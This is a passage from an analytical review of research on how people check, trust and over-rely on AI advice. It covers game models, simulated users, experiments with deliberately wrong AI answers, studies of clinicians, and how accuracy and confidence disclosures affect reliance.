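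The game also simplifies developers, making each either always safe or always unsafe. It leaves out the strategy of earning trust and then abusing it, which Perret and colleagues included. A developer that was safe for three rounds and unsafe for the other seven would earn 3.78 per round from users who never check, but only about 2.40 from users who learn to trust, because those users would probably catch it within a few rounds. About 20% of users would have to check, instead of 11%, to make honesty more profitable than this strategy.

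Finally, the model represents the regulator only as a fixed penalty on every unsafe product in use, whether or not any user notices a problem. Regulators in the models of conditional trust had costs of their own and could stop enforcing. Removing the penalty in this model would raise the threshold only from 11% to 14%, because the penalty is small. The safe outcome that needs no checkers, however, depends on the regulator always enforcing the penalty.

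The checks in this game are also checks on a developer's conduct. A user who looks up one claim in a chatbot's answer may catch a mistake without learning whether the company cuts corners. Looking up claims helps the user directly, as in the one-person rule, but it disciplines developers only if users leave or complain in response to what they find. Explanations and sources might make claims easier to check, which is a question for experiments.

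### Simulated users with limited attention

Subtracting a penalty for each check doesn't account for people running out of attention. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates users who start with a limited supply of effort, use some of it on each check and recover part of it between sessions. The study had no human participants. The answers that the simulated users judged came from a collection of 85,449 answers by humans and ChatGPT to questions on subjects such as medicine and finance.

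For each answer, a simulated user guesses whether a human or an AI wrote it and then accepts it, checks it or discards it. The choice depends on the user's trust in that kind of source, the effort the user has left and the stakes. Trust changes with experience, and an answer accepted unchecked counts 0.3 times as much as a checked one.

Zerhoudi ran 200 users through 50 sessions of ten answers each. The table compares them with users who had unlimited effort and users who accepted every answer. Regret is, in effect, the share of answers that a user accepted even though they were false. The middle column shows regret for medicine and finance. The trust error is the gap between a user's trust in a source and how often that source was right.

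| Simulated users | Answers checked | High-stakes regret | Trust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited effort | 34.5% | 0.122 | 0.162 |
| Unlimited effort | 70.2% | 0.051 | 0.175 |
| Accept everything | 0% | 0.171 | 0.121 |

The simulated users with limited effort spent it where the stakes were high. In medicine their regret was 0.124, compared with 0.176 for users who accepted everything. On casual questions from Reddit, both groups had a regret of 0.172. The one-person rule recommends spending effort this way, but Zerhoudi built a similar rule into the users, so the result isn't evidence that people do this.

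Zerhoudi writes that users with limited effort achieved 94% of the reduction in high-stakes regret that unlimited checking achieved, with about half the checks. But in the table of results, regret fell by 0.049 with limited effort and by 0.120 without a limit, which makes the figure 41%.

Users who never checked also had the most accurate trust, which is odd because checking is supposed to inform trust in this model. The likely reason is that a simulated check gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, but users treat its result as certain. A source that is right 94% of the time would then seem right only about 76% of the time, so users who checked often would underestimate its reliability.

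## Experiments in which the AI is wrong

The models of checking had to assume how often users would catch a mistake. Experimenters can measure this by secretly making an AI give wrong advice and counting the people who follow it.

### Reasoning problems and a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They preregistered their predictions and methods for all three. The problems were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

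Each participant worked through seven problems of this kind. Those with access to AI had a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For each problem, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the window and typed their own final answers.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory, with 121 people who had no chatbot and 238 who had one. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice. They opened the chat on only about half of the problems, so their averages include many answers given without seeing the advice. When they opened it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they could tell the two apart,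 but not well.

The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who didn't. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not measurably less confident than people who got fewer.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On the one problem everyone did without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Shaw and Nave expected hurried people to rely on the AI more, but they opened the chat slightly less often (on 49.9% of problems, against 53.9%). Among people who used it at least twice, those with the time limit got 71% right when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. Without the limit, the figures were 80% and 20%. Hurried people who used the chatbot therefore did much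 better when it was right than unhurried people did alone.

### Payment and feedback

The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. About half of its 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they were right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
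| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback improved discernment, since people followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often. Sensitivity, the d′ of signal detection theory, rises from about 0.3 to about 1.2 on these figures. (The measure is rough here because it includes people who would have given the chatbot's answer anyway.)

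However, paid participants also did much better without the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored 19 points below their unaided result, while unpaid participants scored 12 points below theirs. Each person was given only one problem without the chatbot, so the difference between 19 and 12 could easily be chance. Payment and feedback seem to have made people think harder about every problem, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice.

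The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, because participants got both or neither. They also had little time to learn that the chatbot was unreliable. About three wrong answers were available, and participants had the chat open roughly half the time, so a typical person would have seen one or two.

### Who resisted

Across the three experiments, people who opened the chat and found a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and got the problem right 19.7% of the time, and in the remaining 7.1% of cases they rejected it but made a different mistake.

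People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong answers. In the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above the average on trust had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so as someone with average trust. People who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow wrong answers in the combined data, though neither trait reliably predicted who followed the chatbot in the second experiment. The trust result is hard to interpret because participants filled in the questionnaire after the problems. Some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and, without feedback, had no reason to regret it.

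### Whether "surrender" is the right word

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own judgement. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. In the combined analysis, they count it as surrender when a participant follows a wrong answer, and as offloading when the participant rejects it and answers correctly.

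This classification depends on results and doesn't measure scrutiny. It counts people as having surrendered even if they read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, and it leaves out people who copied a right answer without reading it.

Unlike the standard design, the experiments also did not record people's answers before they saw the advice, and the wrong advice was the same mistake that people tend to make on their own. Someone who was already sure that the ball cost 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot agree, counts as having followed it. The accuracy figures don't have this problem. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, and people saw it on 52.8% of the problems. If it had no effect on people who never saw it, it turned about 27 right answers into wrong ones for every 100 times someone looked. That is a large effect, but only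 about a third of the 80 times in 100 that people "followed" the advice. In most of the other cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Shaw and Nave's main finding but notes that they did not test whether a chatbot's human-like features cause it. They also didn't compare the chatbot with a human adviser or a printed answer key, so the experiments don't show that people defer to AI more than they would to another source. This limits the support for their larger theory, which treats AI as a "System 3" of human thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. People who regarded the chatbot as an ordinary adviser with a good reputation would have produced much the same results.

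### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who can't judge an answer can decline to give one, but Shaw and Nave didn't measure whether they did. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) set out to measure this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

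In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. The tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In the next three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, these participants saw a reminder of this rule at every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

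| Experiment | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Third, no payment | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Across the three experiments, unpaid participants' accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the fourth experiment without payment, wrong answers rose from 40 to 87 per 100 questions. On balance, 30 of the extra 47 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have reached. Unpaid participants' average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the third experiment, the only one that measured it.

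Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The second part of the prediction failed in all three experiments. Payment had no clear effect on declining in the third experiment and a small one in the fourth, where the effect was about the same with and without AI. Payment did change how people used the AI. In the fourth experiment, it reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised their accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%.

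Participants would still have done better to ignore the AI. Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI in the fourth experiment would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average participant without it. The basic fee was only £0.30.

### Whether the participants were being unreasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, but argue that this can't explain their results, because nobody can sensibly delegate to a tool that is nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that the tool was nearly always wrong. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile on average whenever the answer had more than a 50% chance of being right. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If we read that number as a probability, they were right to answer, given what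 they believed, and their mistake was to believe the AI. Fok and Weld raised the same problem with judging reliance by how a decision turned out.

When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A person used to such models could reasonably expect a chatbot to know about films.

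Yet the effect of payment is hard to explain if people simply believed the AI. Payment gave them no new information about the AI's reliability, but they consulted the AI less and were right more often. Some of them probably had doubts they hadn't bothered to act on when nothing depended on the answer. A small payment led them to act on only some of these doubts, and nobody knows how much more cautious the risk of a large loss would make them.

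### When bad advice costs someone else

A person who follows bad advice may also harm others. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) describes an experiment on this using a game about trusting strangers. In each round, one player either keeps some money or sends all of it to a partner. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the partner then keeps everything or returns half. If the first player starts with 10 points, sending them brings back either 15 or nothing, so sending them is better on average only if the chance that the partner shares is above two thirds.

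In one round, the first player gets advice based on the partner's past decisions. The experimenters label the advice as coming from either an expert or an AI. If the AI recommends keeping the money when the partner would have shared, and the first player follows that advice, the first player misses a gain of 5 points and the partner misses 15.

*Trust and reliance on AI* (2024), by the same team, reports the results. Just knowing that the advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much, even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often led to worse outcomes for them and for others. Unlike Shaw and Nave's experiment, this one compared advice from different sources.

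The study also uses a looser standard of over-reliance. Nobody can know what a partner will do, so the researchers counted following advice that went against intuition as a sign of too much trust. They judged what was intuitive from the players' own reports and from the choices of a group that received no advice. A player might reasonably think that the AI had noticed a pattern in the partner's record that they had missed, although players saw its advice only once and had no evidence that it was good. The effect of the label may not be stable. Schreck and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm reversed which one people preferred to follow.

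### Clinicians

Professionals can use their own knowledge to check an AI's answer, and their mistakes matter more than a wrong answer to a film question. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for accepting a machine's recommendation and disregarding evidence against it. The opposite problem was more common in the largest recent set of results on clinicians.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reanalysed four studies of medical diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. In all four studies, the clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and could then change it. Three of the four AI systems were simulated, and the AI was right 70–80% of the time.

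Campagner and colleagues score automation bias as the odds that a clinician abandons a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, divided by the odds that the clinician sticks with the right one. They score "self-anchoring bias" the same way for clinicians who start out wrong and receive right advice, dividing the odds of rejecting the advice by the odds of accepting it. On either measure, a score of 1 means that clinicians make the mistake as often as they avoid it.

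| Study | Clinicians | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 12 | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Heart traces | 21 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| All | 330 | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Overall, clinicians who were right rejected wrong advice about five times in six (an RSR of roughly 0.84), but those who were wrong accepted right advice only about one time in three (an RAIR of roughly 0.33). The two ratios add up to more than 1, so the clinicians had some discernment, but they relied on the AI too little to benefit much from it. These figures largely reflect the endoscopy study, which supplied most of the decisions.

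The radiologists who read knee scans barely used the AI. Campagner and colleagues recommend telling such specialists more about what the AI can do. But those radiologists were right 79% of the time without help, and the AI was right 80% of the time, so when they disagreed, each was about equally likely to be right. The radiologists needed to know which disagreements to take seriously, and it isn't obvious that they should have deferred more often in general.

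By contrast, novice clinicians in the heart-trace study who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation changed their minds in about a quarter of cases, always to the AI's answer.

Other experiments have found much more automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on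 those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors who received the flawed recommendations would have done better without AI.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

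These studies differ in too many ways for a single cause to explain the contrast with Campagner and colleagues. One likely cause is that the clinicians in that study had already recorded a diagnosis, which they could compare with the advice and perhaps wanted to defend. Another is the run of ten correct suggestions in the mammogram study, which gave readers a reason to trust the eleventh. The difficulty of checking may also matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

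### Whether planted errors are too common

The AI was wrong almost every time in the film experiments, half the time in Shaw and Nave's, and in 30% of the later mammograms. A good current model makes far fewer mistakes on most questions people ask. People who habitually follow AI advice might therefore do badly in these experiments but well elsewhere. Shaw and Nave grant that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal.

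The paper's figures support this more strongly than its title suggests. In the first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, so access to the chatbot raises average accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. Even though it was right only half the time in the experiment, people with access to it got about 51% right, compared with 46% for people without it. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have scored about 69%. They would have scored 95% by copying every answer, so their biggest mistake would have been not opening the chat.

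Rejecting advice can also make results worse, because the more accurate an AI is, the more discernment people need to improve on it. In the third experiment, people with payment and feedback rejected 42.3% of wrong advice and 7.8% of right advice, a ratio of about 5.4. With that level of discernment, people would improve on an AI that was right less than about 84% of the time, but would do worse than a more accurate one. For people without payment or feedback, the limit was about 62%. Both limits are high estimates, because they assume that everyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one.

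Evidence from ordinary medical work is also milder. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted real consultations. If doctors had simply adopted its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it, but a computer classifier told the two sets apart barely better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

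### Whether rare errors are harder to catch

The main counterargument is that people become worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. If so, the experiments may understate how often people accept the mistakes of an accurate system.

The first of two reasons to expect this is that operators check a highly reliable system less as its failures become rarer, according to automation research from 1997 and 2010 summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Under the rule for a single rational user, the user should also check less.

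People also miss rare things even while they are looking for them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people who label images to train AI systems. When targets were rarer, people missed a larger share of them but raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment where 10% of the images contained a target, people missed more than half of the targets.

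Combining several reviewers' judgements, which usually reduces errors, led to more misses there when most individuals were already missing the target. If each reviewer independently misses 55% of targets, for instance, a majority vote of seven misses about 61%. An organisation that has several people check an AI's output and goes with the majority could have the same problem.

These labellers were looking for targets in images, and checking a chatbot's reasoning may be different. The fall in false alarms also suggests that at least part of the change was in how much evidence people wanted before reporting a target, not just in their ability to see one. Wanting more evidence for something rare is sensible, unless missing it would have very serious consequences.

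Even if people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, they may still accept fewer in total. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and users accept 80% of the wrong ones. They accept 400 wrong answers. If only 2% of the answers are wrong and users accept every answer, they accept 20 wrong ones. A user who cares about being right is much better off with the second system, even though they have stopped checking.

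A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's remaining mistakes has no safeguard if the doctors catch none, and those 20 mistakes may include some that a doctor working alone would never have made. The prevalence effect is therefore a better argument against relying on human review to make a good system safe than against using the system.

The experiments with planted errors can't show how fast vigilance declines as errors become rarer, because each used roughly one error rate. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree. A direct test would give different groups the same problems with an AI that is wrong 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. It would need many participants, because at 1% a person who answered 100 questions would see only about one error.

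## Experiments on telling users how reliable a system is

Most participants in the experiments with planted errors did not know how often the AI would be wrong. A company could tell its users this by publishing an accuracy figure for the whole system or by showing a confidence level next to each answer. An accuracy figure can help people choose a system, and a confidence level might help them decide which answers to reject.

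### Choosing among good and poor systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy figures in a simulated market for AI systems. The idea comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument that buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons") will only pay an average price. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

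The 330 participants each made 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a photo of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, with a new set of ten every round. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth £0.10, whether it came from the person or the AI. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

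Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, 3, 6 or 9 of the ten systems were poor. Participants knew that this number stayed the same throughout, but the experimenters didn't tell them what it was. The groups also differed in what they could see:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they saw each system's accuracy on a test, which was about 65% or about 90%. Every good system had the high figure, but so did a third of the poor ones, because a system trained on unrepresentative data can do well on a test and badly in use.
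- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good systems with certainty. Only one group of 30 people had this information, and 9 of their ten systems were poor.

An accuracy figure can be valuable even if some poor systems have a high one. When 6 of the ten systems are poor, a person who picks at random has a 40% chance of getting a good one. But four of the poor systems show the low figure, so a sensible person will avoid them. Six systems with the high figure remain, and four of those are good. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

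P(good, given a high figure) = (0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.67

A good system earns 27 coins per decision on average, and a poor one earns 4.5. Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people working alone would be right 55% of the time and so earn 16.5. Delegating to a random system earns 13.5, which is 3 coins less than working alone. Delegating to a system with the high figure earns 19.5, which is 3 coins more. The same calculation for the other groups gives these average gains and losses per decision:

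| Poor systems out of ten | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.75 | +7.69 | not tested |
| 6 | −3 | +3 | not tested |
| 9 | −9.75 | −6.38 | +10.5 |

(Erlei and colleagues print slightly different amounts in the top and bottom rows, but they agree on which are gains and which are losses.)

### Better choices but no more delegation

Partial disclosure had no measurable effect on how often people delegated, although Erlei and colleagues had predicted that people would delegate more as they learned more about the systems. The published counts imply that, across the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure, people delegated 60% of decisions when 3 systems were poor, 48% when 6 were and 33% when 9 were. People would have earned most on average by always delegating when 3 systems were poor and never delegating when 9 were, so they responded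 in the right direction but not strongly enough.

Partial disclosure led people to avoid poor systems more often. In every ten decisions, they got about 1.2 more right when 3 systems were poor and about 0.8 more when 6 were. When 9 were poor, the improvement was about 0.3, which could easily be chance.

People in Erlei and colleagues' experiment seem to have used the accuracy figures fairly well, although the paper concludes that they used them less effectively when poor systems were common. The figures were less informative when most systems were poor. The paper says that people with partial disclosure chose poor systems 15 percentage points too often when 6 of the ten systems were poor, and 55 points too often when 9 were. But when 9 were poor, three of the four systems with a high figure were poor, so someone who always chose a high figure would get a poor system 75% of the time, and nobody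 could exceed that by 55 points. The numbers make more sense if the comparison is with the share of all ten systems that were poor but had a high figure, which was 20% and 30%. People would then have chosen poor systems about 35% and 85% of the time, when the best they could have managed while delegating was 33% and 75%.

Without accuracy figures, people overestimated the number of poor systems when there were 3 and underestimated it when there were 6 or 9, and their estimates hardly improved with experience.

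The poor systems in this experiment were unusually bad. They answered yes-or-no questions correctly only 15% of the time, far worse than a coin toss. Smaller differences between real products would be harder to notice but also matter less. The experiment fixed prices and the supply of systems, so it doesn't show whether accuracy figures would drive poor products out of the market. In the game models, by contrast, developers acted more safely when checking was easier.

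### Why people keep decisions for themselves

Participants with full disclosure could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than the 810 they could have expected from always delegating. This implies that they were right on only about half of the decisions they made themselves.

That looks like the opposite of the last section's results, where people followed wrong advice most of the time. One difference is that people in those experiments could reject the AI's answer after seeing it, while Erlei and colleagues' participants had to give up the decision before seeing the answer, which is a bigger step. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI whatever its reliability figures, but their experiment can't separate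 these explanations.

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments on AI, mostly from 2020 to 2026. In one, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, feedback on performance made people rely on AI more but rarely removed their wish for control. Ivanova-Stenzel also found that people made too little use of human agents who were demonstrably better than they were, so some of the reluctance to rely on AI may have nothing to do with AI. Dargnies and colleagues found that managers often made hiring decisions themselves when an algorithm would have made better ones, because they overestimated their own ability. Feedback on their own errors led managers to delegate more, but explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it.

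This last result suggests why an accuracy figure may not be enough. Someone who believes they are right 95% of the time has no reason to delegate to a system that is right 90% of the time, even if they believe that figure. They would also need to know how often they are right themselves.

Irlenbusch warns against generalising too far from any of these experiments. Laboratory and online studies can identify what causes a change in behaviour, but the size of that change may be different elsewhere, and the results of field experiments depend on the particular organisation and its people. The review is also selective and doesn't average the results across studies. It therefore supports the general finding that people often keep decisions they would do better to delegate, but gives no reason to expect the 58% figure to hold in a hospital or a bank.

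### Confidence in a single answer

An AI's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Suppose an AI gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. Its scores are calibrated if 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right.

A user who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question could follow the AI when it shows 90% confidence and rely on their own judgement when it shows 60%. Out of 100 questions, half of each kind, they would get 80 right on average (45 plus 35), compared with 75 if they always followed the AI and 70 if they never did. If the AI showed 80% for the less reliable answers, the user would have reason to follow it every time and would get only 75 right.

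Calibrated scores help the user decide which answers to reject only if they are also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the AI showed 75% for every answer, its scores would still be calibrated, because 75 of the 100 answers are right, but the user couldn't use them to tell which answers to reject.

### When confidence is misleading

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI and could change their answers. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had been right about 26% of the time. Each piece of advice came with an Italian phrase meaning that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

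On 8 puzzles, the phrase expressed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated advice. On 7 puzzles, the phrase was misleading, expressing high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the other 5, it expressed moderate confidence.

The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching phrases and by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. Fregosi and colleagues also measured automation bias and its opposite with the same kind of odds that Campagner and colleagues used for clinicians. Converting those odds into percentages gives a rough picture of how people responded to each phrase:

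| Confidence shown | Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | Rejected wrong advice after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 68% |
| Moderate | 41% | 93% |
| Low | 14% | 88% |

People accepted more of both kinds of advice when the AI's confidence was high than when it was low. This helps if high confidence usually goes with right answers and does harm if it doesn't. In this experiment, the AI's confidence was poor evidence of whether its answers were right, because the high and low phrases were accurate only 8 times out of 15. A participant who knew this would have had little reason to pay attention to them.

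The phrases may not account for all of the difference between 20 points and 2. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same phrase attached to each, so the puzzles with misleading phrases may have been harder, a problem Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. They also kept wrong advice and misleading phrases out of the first three puzzles so that people wouldn't distrust the AI too soon, which may have taught participants to take the phrases seriously.

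On a four-point scale, people rated the advice as more useful when confidence was high (2.48) than when it was low (1.87). Whether the phrase matched the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that designs its product around customers' ratings would therefore have reason to make it sound confident even when it is likely to be wrong.

Exaggerated confidence might sometimes help users. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. This is plausible where people would otherwise ignore good advice. But the company would have to show users a false number and know that they were relying on the AI too little. The exaggeration would worsen the decisions of any users who were already relying on it too much.

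### Telling people that the scores are off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people without it were right about 65% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average.

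In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photos without feedback and then judged 30 more. Only 26% of those with an overconfident AI and 29% of those with an underconfident AI recognised it as such. Participants adopted the overconfident AI's advice more often and the underconfident AI's less often, and both groups improved less than the group with accurate confidence scores.

Before the practice round in the second experiment, participants read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each practice photo they learned whether they had been right, and at the end of the round they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. About three quarters of the participants whose AI was overconfident or underconfident now recognised the problem.

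| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted, first → second experiment | Gain in accuracy, first → second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% → 45% | 6.5 → 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% → 59% | 11.9 → 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% → 46% | 7.2 → 8.0 points |

The warning and feedback led people with the overconfident AI to follow wrong advice less often but also to reject correct advice more often, so their accuracy didn't measurably improve. They overcorrected, following the AI's advice 46% of the time, compared with 57–59% for people given accurate confidence scores.

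Participants who were told the AI was underconfident had a reason to follow it more, since it was right more often than its scores suggested. But they didn't adopt its predictions measurably more often, and they rated them as less trustworthy than people without the information did. Participants seem to have treated any fault in the scores as a fault in the AI, although its answers were just as accurate as before.

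The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, because the same people got both. The warnings may also have made the problem seem bigger than it was. The example for the overconfident AI described a system that showed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The real gap was 10 points.

A developer who knows enough to issue such a warning can often correct the scores instead. Subtracting ten points from every score would have made the overconfident AI well calibrated by the study's definition, which compares only the averages. Li and colleagues also regard better calibration as the fundamental solution, but they think users still need to know when an AI system's scores are inaccurate.

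### Confident words and guesses

When chatbots express confidence, they usually do so in words. Fregosi and colleagues chose phrases over percentages because people disagree about what a percentage means. One earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence, and another had treated it as medium. However, the accuracy of a phrase is harder to check, because "highly confident" doesn't specify a success rate, whereas a researcher can test whether an AI that shows 75% is right three times in four.

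The phrases in that experiment were also short, fixed and separate from the answer. A chatbot's expressions of doubt vary in wording and can be buried in a long reply, so people may respond to them less consistently. Li and colleagues note that language models can state their confidence in words when prompted, but that some give wrong answers very confidently.

A model expresses doubt most clearly by declining to answer. Its guessing rate is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly.

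How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer affects how much a user can infer from the fact that it answered. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One guesses on 60% of the other 40, so it gives 24 wrong answers, which is 29% of all its answers. The other guesses on 5% of them, so it gives two wrong answers, or about 3% of its answers. Users can trust the second model's answers much more, although it knows no more than the first.

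The guessing rate has to be read together with accuracy, since a model could reach 0% by declining every question. It also leaves out every question the model got right, so it isn't the share of a model's everyday answers that are wrong. But it still matters, because Marcoccia and colleagues found that people almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they had an AI's answer, and a model that declined would have given them no answer to copy.

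### What European law requires companies to disclose

The European Union's AI Act already requires some disclosure to the public, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. Companies must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

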